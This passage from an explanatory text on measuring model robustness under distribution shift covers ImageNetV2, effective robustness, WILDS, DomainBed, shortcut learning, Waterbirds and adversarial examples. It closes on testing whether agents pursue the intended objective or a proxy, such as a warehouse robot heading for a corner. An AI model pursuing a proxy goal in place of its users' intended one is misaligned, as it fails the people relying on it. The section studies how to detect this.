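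It is also unclear how well ImageNet-C results predict robustness to natural shifts. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

### Collecting the test set again

A gentler test is to collect a new test set the same way as the original and see whether the score changes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same years, then paid workers on the same platform to check them under the same instructions. The resulting 10,000 new images are now known as ImageNetV2. Since the classes, source and labelling procedure were the same,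 the score should ideally stay the same too.

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let S be the old test set, which comes from the distribution D, let S′ be the new test set, which comes from D′, and let L be the error rate on each. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

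The last bracket is sampling error, which should be at most about one point with 10,000 images. The first bracket reflects adaptation to the old test set, and the results show little sign of it. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Researchers had spent almost a decade choosing designs that scored well on the old images. If that had inflated the old scores, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained least on the new images.

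That leaves the middle bracket, a real difference between the distributions. When Recht and colleagues built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. A small difference in how the images were chosen therefore caused a drop of more than ten points. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on the original and new images, so the new ones are not unfairly hard.

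ImageNetV2 has since become raw material for harder tests. *Suppress and Diversify* applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to it.

### Effective robustness

Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% after a shift, while model B's falls from 90% to 76%. Model B is more accurate after the shift, but it lost 14 points and model A lost only 5. Taori and colleagues use this example to argue that neither accuracy after the shift nor the size of the drop measures robustness well by itself, because both depend on the model's accuracy on the standard test.

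They propose to ask how a model compares with what one would expect from its standard score. They plot standard accuracy against shifted accuracy for many ordinary models and fit a line β. The *effective robustness* of a model f is its accuracy under shift minus the accuracy the line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted the line β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, with accuracies in percent. A model that scores 80% on the original test should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points, even though its accuracy fell by 9 points.

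The table applies the same line to four models that Recht and colleagues tested.

| Model | Original accuracy | Predicted new accuracy | Actual new accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 | +5.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 | +1.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 | +0.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 | +0.4 |

Fisher vectors, a method from before deep networks, appears the most robust of the four only because a straight line was used for accuracies, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. Taori and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the line after a logit transformation, which *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) writes as ln(x) − ln(1 − x) for an accuracy x between 0 and 1. On that scale, a line through AlexNet and ResNet-152 predicts 25.8% for Fisher vectors. The actual figure is slightly lower, so the method no longer appears more robust.

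The method works only if ordinary models lie close to a line, which they often do. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracies on pairs of distributions. On a scale much like the logit, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNetV2 and 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same distribution moved it along the line but not off it. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods lay on the same line as deep networks.

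Few models scored above the line. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, and their gains were small. One model trained on 300 million images held by Google had an effective robustness of 1.1 points, but another trained on the same collection was 0.23 points below the line. More data alone doesn't seem to improve effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that varying the size of the training set while keeping its distribution the same did not affect effective robustness.

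A model can have a positive value and still be less accurate on shifted data than it would be without special training. The models trained on images altered to fool them were on average 6.7 points above the line on neighbouring video frames, yet the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without this training. They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the line predicted very low accuracy for them on the frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that a special method produces.

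The definition becomes harder to apply when models differ in what they trained on. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, learned to match images from the web with their captions. The ImageNet test is itself a shift for CLIP, so the line starts from a score that is not in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows the effect by plotting ImageNetV2 accuracy against accuracy on two standard tests, one for ImageNet and one for a collection of web photographs, with a separate line for the models trained on each. A claim that a web-trained model is "effectively robust" should state which test supplied the baseline.

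### Hospitals, regions and users left out of training

ImageNetV2 keeps everything as similar as possible to the original ImageNet, but someone installing a classifier in a new hospital needs to know how it performs when many things differ at once. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Some hold out whole sources of data, such as a hospital in the tumour data, cameras in the wildlife data, and users in the product reviews. The task and the set of labels stay fixed, but anything else that differs between sources can change, so the score measures performance on a new source without identifying which difference caused the loss.

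How each dataset scores its results also matters. In the satellite task, models train on images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and the reported score is accuracy in the region where the model is least accurate. For the product reviews, the main score is accuracy for the user at the tenth percentile. These scores are stricter than an average over all cases, and a model can improve its average without improving them.

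The tumour data, called Camelyon17, are the clearest exception to the linear relation. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue in different ways. Miller and colleagues trained many networks on some hospitals, tested them on another, and found that accuracy on the familiar hospitals barely predicted accuracy at the new one. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Much of this spread remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images, reduced the spread but did not remove it. The test used only one new hospital, so a network that did well there might still fail at another.

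*DomainBed*, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), applies the same design to seven existing image collections. One contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. An evaluator trains a model on three styles, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each style has been held out once.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that tuning can easily spoil such a test. Tamang and colleagues distinguish domain adaptation, where developers may use unlabelled data from the new domain, from domain generalization, where they may use none. Even in domain generalization, developers have to choose a learning rate and a time to stop training. If they keep whichever version scores best on sketches, they have used the sketches, and the result describes a system adjusted to the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran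 every method under three rules for choosing settings, one of which deliberately allowed this, and asked researchers to state which rule they use. With equal tuning, no special method beat ordinary training by more than about one point.

Recent work has questioned whether tests of this kind are still hard enough, or hard in the right way. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated. CLIP does well on them without further training, possibly because its training data contained the same images or similar ones. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (ICLR 2026) criticizes the shifts the benchmarks contain. Models that rely on misleading cues should do worse when those cues change. Yet on many popular benchmarks ordinary training does best, and models that score higher on familiar data also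 score higher on unfamiliar data. The paper attributes this to datasets in which the harmful cues never change. If that is right, a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence about how a model handles correlation shift. Averages also call for caution, because *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooling mixed examples can itself produce the linear relation between familiar and unfamiliar scores.

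### Splitting a drop into its parts

A model's score can fall at a new hospital because the patients are different or because the same signs now go with different diagnoses. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky divide the drop between these two causes in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023).

Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under each. Comparing R_P with R_Q makes sense only for inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution S, which gives high weight to inputs common in both and none to inputs missing from either. If p and q are the densities of the inputs, the density of S is proportional to pq/(p + q). The change in loss then splits exactly:

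E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle term compares the two settings on the same inputs, so it measures the effect of a changed relation between input and label. The outer terms measure the effect of changed inputs. The left term is the loss from meeting more of the hard cases that training covered, and the right term is the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

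Suppose a hospital trained a classifier on patients of whom 75% were adults under 65 and 25% were older. At a new hospital, 25% of patients are adults under 65, 25% are older and 50% are children. The new hospital also confirms diagnoses with a more sensitive laboratory test, so some patients whom the old hospital would have called healthy count as ill. The error rates below are made up.

| Group | Share at old hospital | Share at new hospital | Share in S | Error at old hospital | Error at new hospital |
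|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 10% |
| Older adults | 25% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Children | 0% | 50% | 0% | unknown | 40% |

Overall error rises from 8% to 30%, an increase of 22 points. Under the shared distribution, the old hospital's error rates give 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 10.4%, and the new hospital's give 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18%. So 2.4 points come from a higher proportion of older patients, 7.6 from the changed relation between X-ray and diagnosis, and 12 from moving to the new hospital's own patient mix, which includes many children.

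Pictures of children would help with the 12 points, but pictures labelled by the old laboratory test would do nothing for the 7.6. In practice the evaluator doesn't know the densities p and q, so Cai and colleagues estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives x a probability π(x) of being new, then weighting old cases by π(x) and new cases by 1 − π(x) turns both samples into samples from S. The method needs labelled cases from the new setting.

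This also avoids the difficulty that Chen and Xia raise about concept shift when old and new inputs do not overlap. The old hospital has no error rate for children, and the calculation doesn't need one. But the method then can't determine whether the rule for children has changed, and it attributes their whole contribution to changed inputs. Chen and Xia use their own measures to derive an upper limit on the error in the new setting. This limit depends on both kinds of shift and on how sharply the model's output and loss can vary, but it doesn't show how much of the error comes from each kind of shift.

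The split also depends on what counts as the input. If the classifier receives only X-rays and the new patients smoke more, the same X-ray may correspond to a different risk. This would count as a changed relation, but it might count as changed inputs if the input included smoking history.

### New levels for agents, altered problems for language models

For agents, the closest counterpart to a held-out test set is a game that can generate new levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced *Procgen*, a set of 16 such games. In its standard hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels and then plays levels drawn from the game's full range. The rules, controls and reward stay the same, while the layout and appearance change. Because scoring ranges differ between games, the reported score is (R − R_min) / (R_max −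 R_min), where R is the agent's average reward and R_min and R_max are constants for each game. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

The same generator produces the training and test levels, so a poor score on the test levels shows that the agent overfitted to the training levels, which is not quite the same as failing after a shift. A good score doesn't show what the agent was pursuing, just as the warehouse robot's held-out runs didn't. In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, the coin is always at the far end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues had to move it to tell whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

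Procgen suits agents that learn its games from scratch. But nobody outside the company that built a language model can list its training data, so evaluators need another way to make new cases. One option is to alter problems the model may already know. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from a popular test into templates and filled each one 50 times with different names and numbers. The reasoning needed stays the same, and evaluators can measure both how far a model's score falls and how much it varies across the 50 versions.

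Most models did somewhat worse on the altered problems, though the fall was very small for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested. Mirzadeh and colleagues then added a sentence that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five from the total. Such additions lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and by about 17% for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. If accuracy falls when only the numbers change, the model may have memorised the original problem, in which case its original score was too high. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead tests whether the model can ignore irrelevant information. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the models of 2026.

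Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch so that they would know what the training data contained. The models learned to transform strings of letters, for instance by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, using chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers could then change one thing at a time, such as the combination of transformations, the length of the string or the format of the question. Models that were nearly perfect on familiar cases failed badly on unfamiliar combinations and lengths, often while still writing fluent steps. A little further training on the new cases restored much of the performance.

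Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from training and works only on problems close to those patterns. Their experiment supports this for the models they trained, which were tiny and had seen only letter puzzles. Such limited training let the researchers be certain what was new to the models, but it also made the models less like the systems people use. A large model has seen thousands of kinds of procedure and may combine them in ways that a small one can't.

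### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

A different approach is to invent environments from scratch. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of general reasoning, released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. Its environments are small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation scores leading models on an unpublished set, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

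When the benchmark was released, the highest-scoring leading model was Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7% on 3 September. The benchmark measures performance on unfamiliar games, but it can't measure a drop in performance because the games have no familiar versions for comparison. The rise in scores could reflect a more general ability to learn unfamiliar rules, or more training on games of this kind since the benchmark appeared. The scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

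The same model also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different *harness*, the software that passes the model each observation, sends its chosen action back to the game and manages how much of the history it can see. The 62.7% came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The 99.9% came from its Provider Adapter harness, which manages the history using features OpenAI designed. The foundation reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and treats the lower one as the score to compare with other models.

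Astra could therefore solve nearly all the games, but with the standard software it often didn't. This is possibly because a player that can no longer see its early moves also loses what it learned about the rules, but the two totals don't establish the cause. A common harness is fairer for ranking models, but a low score with one harness is only weak evidence that a model can't handle unfamiliar environments. This includes the very low scores from March. An evaluator who finds a capability failure should try at least one other set-up before attributing it to the model.

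### Faulty items and inputs that are no longer new

Some test items are too damaged for anyone to answer. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object completely. If one image in ten shows nothing recognisable, even a perfect classifier will lose about ten percentage points of accuracy. This affects every model, so their ranking may not change, but the measured drop will overstate how much capability is lost. Wrong labels have a similar effect. Taori and colleagues mention a critic who found doubtful labels in ObjectNet, though a substantial drop remained after he allowed for them. Testing people on the same items, as was done with ImageNetV2, is a good check.

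A harder problem is that the test inputs may not be new to the model. When classifiers trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, a blurred picture was clearly out of distribution. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a huge collection of web images that many models train on, and easily found noisy, blurred and heavily compressed examples. We therefore can't tell from a web-trained model's high score on ImageNet-C whether it handles unfamiliar images well or saw many similar ones in training.

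Li and colleagues designed six stranger distortions in response. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical strips. In a neural network's feature space, they measured a distance from LAION of about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also treat the larger distance as evidence that the new images are harder. That inference is weaker, since an image can be hard because the distortion has destroyed the information in it.

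Further training on images with the same distortions raised one large model's accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical strips, so the distortions had left most of the information in the images. If a developer's training data had included such mosaics, the model would have gained up to 35 points, and an evaluator who didn't know about the mosaics would have mistaken the gain for robustness.

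Nineteen people also classified the distorted images in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, although people did better on the most severe vertical strips. Only a few years earlier, people had outperformed models by a wide margin on distorted images. Li and colleagues take the change as a sign of real progress in handling unexpected input. However, the models' mistakes agreed only partly with people's, and the models probably also used cues such as the background. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on the new distortions, because the benchmark would then lose its value, as ImageNet-C did.

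## Testing classifiers for reliance on the wrong cue

A drop in accuracy measures how much performance a classifier lost, but not which cue it was using. The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. A model that relies on the tube can do well on such data and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

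The tube is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the diagnosis but isn't what makes it correct. Researchers call the link between such a cue and the label a spurious correlation. Failures caused by shortcuts are the hardest to sort into capability and objective failures, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut still answers confidently and consistently.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its simplest example, a small network is trained to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network correctly classifies new images with the same layout. But when a star appears in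 one of the moons' corners, the network classifies it as a moon, because it has learned positions instead of shapes.

The LessWrong forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* gives each cue a numerical strength that predicts which one a classifier will adopt when two cues are correlated in training. In the post's toy experiments, classifiers usually followed the stronger cue. Strength depends on the classification method, so two methods could learn different shortcuts from the same data.

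### Images whose cues conflict

An evaluator can find out which cue a classifier uses by testing it on images in which two cues indicate different classes. The best-known examples combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

The evaluator starts with ordinary pictures of cats and elephants and keeps those that the classifier gets right. Otherwise a wrong answer later on might only mean that it can't recognise cats. Software then repaints each cat with the surface of an elephant while leaving the outline in place. Finally, the evaluator asks the classifier for a label and counts how often it gives the category of the shape, the category of the texture, or something else. The usual summary is

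shape share = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Suppose a classifier goes by shape on 300 of 1,000 images, by texture on 500, and gives an unrelated answer on 200. Its shape share, which excludes the unrelated answers, is 300/800, or 37.5%. A second classifier that goes by shape on 30 images, by texture on 50, and by neither on 920 has the same shape share, but it has mostly stopped recognising anything. An evaluator should also report the unrelated answers, because they look like lost capability, while a steady preference for texture looks more like competent use of the wrong cue.

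In earlier work with other colleagues, Geirhos had used such images and found that the ImageNet networks of the time mostly classified them by texture, while people almost always classified them by shape. This shows which cue the networks relied on when both were available, but not that they were unable to use shape.

Newer models can also follow misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on cases involving many different spurious correlations. The best model got 37.9% right. The cases target this weakness, so the figure doesn't estimate how often such models go wrong in ordinary use. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

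### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Another approach uses more ordinary-looking images and scores the classifier separately on each subgroup. Sagawa and colleagues made the standard example, *Waterbirds*, in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, about 95% of the waterbirds are over water and about 95% of the landbirds are over land, so a classifier can do well by using only the background.

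The evaluator divides the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and calculates accuracy within each. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the four. The table gives invented counts of correct answers for two classifiers and for a rule that uses only the background.

| Group | Images | Classifier A | Classifier B | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 700 | 693 | 644 | 700 |
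| Landbird over water | 50 | 35 | 45 | 0 |
| Waterbird over land | 30 | 12 | 27 | 0 |
| Waterbird over water | 220 | 209 | 198 | 220 |
| Average accuracy | | 94.9% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 40% | 90% | 0% |

Classifier A gets 693 + 35 + 12 + 209 = 949 images right out of 1,000. Its worst group is waterbirds over land, with 12 right out of 30. Classifier B has the lowest average accuracy of the three, below even the rule that ignores the bird, but it has by far the highest worst-group accuracy.

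A low worst-group score does not identify the cue by itself, because one group may just be harder. The waterbirds over land, for example, might be smaller or partly hidden. Comparing the same kind of bird across backgrounds helps. Classifier A gets 95% of waterbirds right over water and 40% over land, and 99% of landbirds right over land and 70% over water. Accuracy is lower for both kinds of bird when the background does not match the label, which is what reliance on the background would produce. Showing the classifier the same bird over both backgrounds would be a better test.

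Small groups also give noisy scores. With 30 images and a true accuracy of 40%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Waterbirds reduces this problem by including many more images of the rare combinations in its test set than in its training set.

Researchers were still using Waterbirds in 2026, when *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* reported average and worst-group accuracy on it. The paper's training method cuts the bird out of each picture and generates four new backgrounds for it. The method does not alter the test images, but an evaluator could use the same procedure to make the paired images needed for a careful diagnosis.

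The main limitation of subgroup scoring is that someone must already suspect the cue, such as the tube in the X-rays, and label every test image for it. Waterbirds may also be an unusually easy case. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) contrasts the simple, strongly shifting cue in Waterbirds with the subtler shifts in collections like DomainBed, where methods that use group labels have less of an advantage. More data also helped in one of the paper's experiments with coloured digits. With 500 training images, ordinary training reached 69% on shifted data, against 82% for a classifier that saw the digits in grey. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90% and 93%.

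### Benchmarks in which the shortcut keeps working

Waterbirds has a false cue built in, but most domain-generalization benchmarks do not. According to *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), the features that mark a domain in these benchmarks generally aren't correlated with particular classes. A collection of sketches contains dogs as well as houses, so a classifier can't use the drawing style to tell them apart. *Spawrious* (2023) says that in the WILDS satellite images, the mix of labels differs between African and other regions, but the test images don't reverse that pattern and differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer.

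*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* turns this into a general criticism. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious cues, then audits the image collections in DomainBed and WILDS, along with a collection of online comments. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, describes one such condition, which is that the relation between the cue and the label must reverse or weaken sufficiently in the new setting.

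On a benchmark from a new hospital, a network that relies on the wrong cue can still outscore one that relies on the right cue. Suppose the appearance of the lung gives the right diagnosis in 80% of cases at every hospital, and the tube gives it in 90% of cases at the hospitals that supplied the training data. One network uses only the lung and another only the tube. At a new hospital where the tube is right in 85% of cases, the tube network still scores higher, 85% to 80%, even though its cue has become less reliable. It would score lower only at a hospital where the tube is right in fewer than 80% of cases.

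This is why the paper treats accuracy on the line, the close relation Miller and colleagues found between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data, as a warning sign in a benchmark. In the example, the tube network does better at the old hospitals, so if it also does better at the new one, the benchmark hasn't penalized the shortcut. The paper proves that the pattern disappears when the paper's conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets in the audit still showed the pattern, which suggests that those datasets don't test for reliance on shortcuts.

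*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can help turn the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data negative. On coloured digits, the correlation was positive with few wrong labels and negative with many. On satellite images with wrong labels, it stayed positive if training stopped before the models had fitted those labels. So when a benchmark lacks accuracy on the line, wrong labels may be part of the reason, and an evaluator should check them before blaming a shortcut alone.

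*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests improving tests by looking for events, such as a pandemic, that changed the cues naturally. According to Stanford HAI, the paper also advises against averaging results across datasets, because results from several datasets that don't test for shortcuts can mask the result from one that does.

### Harm that an average hides

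Even a benchmark that shows accuracy on the line may contain many images on which relying on a shortcut hurts accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues built OODSelect to find such images. They trained many varied models on the familiar data, up to 4,200 for one dataset, and recorded which unfamiliar images each model got right. OODSelect then searches for a subset of the unfamiliar images, of a given size, that minimizes the correlation between the models' accuracy on the familiar data and their accuracy on the subset. If the correlation is strongly negative, models that do better on the familiar data tend to do worse on the subset.

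A search like this could find a pattern that exists only by chance in the models it used. To guard against that, Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to choose the images and another to measure the correlation. The result held when the two groups had different kinds of architecture.

For chest X-rays, the classifiers were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth with 71,433 images. The correlation was 0.86 across all of them, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (about 77%). For wildlife camera photographs, it was 0.89 on the full set from a new location and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 (about 16%). In the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was much smaller, with only 250 of 3,929 sketches.

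Better models can do worse on three-quarters of the images and still do better overall. Suppose model A gets 560 of 800 selected images right and model B gets 544, while on the other 200 images A gets 100 right and B gets 170. Model B gets more right overall, 714 to 660, although it is slightly worse on the selected 80% of the images. The method is limited because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy on the subset falls as accuracy on familiar images rises, not how far it falls. A value of −0.60 over 55,000 images could therefore reflect a small loss.

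The selected images are also not just the hardest ones. The correlation was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong, and strongly positive on random subsets. Selecting the images furthest from the training data in CLIP's feature space often gave a positive correlation and missed the subsets that OODSelect found. An image can therefore be fairly close to the training data overall and still contain a cue that misleads the better models.

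The method finds the images but does not identify the cue. The wildlife subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded images were more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. For the X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. These are useful leads, but Salaudeen and colleagues admit that some cues may have no description a person would understand. They also found positive correlations for vision-language models that they had not trained on the familiar data, but warned against taking this as evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may be new to such a model, or both may have been in its training data.

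### An error or an unwanted feature

One can describe the network that detects tubes as competent at finding tubes or as incompetent at diagnosing collapsed lungs. Langosco and colleagues concede that this distinction is not clear-cut in supervised learning.

A dispute about *adversarial examples* raises the same question. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these mistakes come from non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the image can alter. Many people had taken the mistakes for plain errors.

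"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment with randomly labelled photographs. The researchers took a picture of a dog, for example, picked a random label such as "cat", changed the pixels slightly until a trained network answered "cat", and stored the picture under that label. A training set made this way looks mislabelled to a person. Because the labels were random, a new network could learn them only from the small alterations, not from the visible objects. Yet a network trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs with their proper labels. In another experiment, the researchers took a training set and removed its non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that small pixel changes can alter. Networks trained on what was left were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

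Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He showed that one can also construct alterations that fool a network but don't help a new network learn anything useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that both kinds exist and sets out to measure how common each is. It calls samples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of network weights "adversarial bugs".

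The two kinds correspond fairly well to capability and objective failures. A blind spot in one network's weights resembles a capability failure because it isn't competence at anything. Following a non-robust feature resembles an objective failure because the network is using a pattern that works on ordinary data, and the attacker has separated that pattern from the object it usually goes with, much as the team separated the corner from the bin. An evaluator can look for the difference by checking whether independently trained networks make the same mistake, since they can all learn a pattern in the data but don't share the quirks of one network's weights.

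People may also overestimate how strange these features are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people had to choose which label a computer would give an adversarial image. For most images, they chose correctly more often than chance. So a mistake that looks senseless may still follow a pattern that a person can partly see.

### Retraining only the last layer

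Another way to distinguish capability failures from objective failures is to ask which cues a classifier could have used, rather than which it used. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by retraining only the network's last layer.

Most of an image classifier turns the picture x into a list of numbers, or features, φ(x). The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

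score = w · φ(x) + b

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, froze everything that computes φ, and fitted new weights w and a new constant b on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common, so the background no longer helped to predict the bird.

Suppose φ contains two features, one for the bird and one for the background. Each is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive score means "waterbird". Ordinary training might give the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 3. A waterbird over land then scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the network misclassifies it as a landbird. If retraining changes the weights to 3 and 0, the same picture scores 3 and is classified correctly, using the bird feature that φ already contained.

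Real networks behaved much like this. Even when a network relied heavily on the background, its features often contained the information needed to recognise the bird. Retraining only the last layer matched or beat the specialised methods of the time on standard tests. In a ResNet-50 with two classes, that layer has about 4,100 parameters, compared with more than 23 million in the rest of the network.

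This matters if one defines a model's capabilities to include existing abilities that emerge only through *elicitation*, meaning prompting or a little further training. Under that definition, the original network could recognise waterbirds over land but did not use the ability, so its failure is closer to an objective failure than to a capability failure. If retraining had not helped because no feature distinguished the birds, the same wrong answers would have looked like a missing capability. Langosco and colleagues are right that the answers alone do not distinguish the two kinds of failure, but an experiment on the network can provide some of the missing evidence.

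Retraining the last layer uses new labelled examples, so some of the improvement may come from new learning rather than from features the network already had. An evaluator can check this by repeating the procedure on a network with random weights. If that works nearly as well, the last layer learned most of the task from the new examples. Researchers also commonly pretrain their Waterbirds networks on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. The features for recognising birds may come from that pretraining, and a network for a less familiar subject might lack equivalent features.

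Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on realistic medical data and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group, but the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. The retraining data also has to be balanced for the cue the classifier uses. If the evaluator balances the backgrounds but the classifier relies on the camera's colour tint, retraining may leave the shortcut in place.

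A partial improvement therefore explains only part of the failure. Suppose retraining raises classifier A's accuracy on waterbirds over land from 40% to 70%, while its accuracy on waterbirds over water stays at 95%. The 30-point gain is evidence that A had an ability it did not use, provided the network with random weights gains much less. The remaining 25-point gap could come from features A never learned or from a shortcut that the new weights still use.

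## Testing which goal an agent has learned

An agent's path gives more direct evidence of its goal than a classifier's answers do. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues used agents' paths to provide the first experimental demonstrations of objective failure. They altered simple games so that the intended objective and a suspected proxy were in different places, then recorded which one the agent reached. The results are easy to misread, because an agent can reach the intended objective by accident or miss it through lack of skill.

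### The procedure

A test of this kind has six steps, shown here for the warehouse robot.

1. List what never varied in training. The bin was always red, always in the north-east corner and always under the same lamp.
2. Guess a proxy from one of these constants, such as "carry parcels to the north-east corner".
3. Build distinguishing situations, in which pursuing the proxy gives a worse result than pursuing the intended objective. Moving the bin to the south wall does this, but dimming the lights does not.
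4. Confirm that the robot delivers reliably under training conditions. If it drops one parcel in three even there, its failures in the test say little about its goal.
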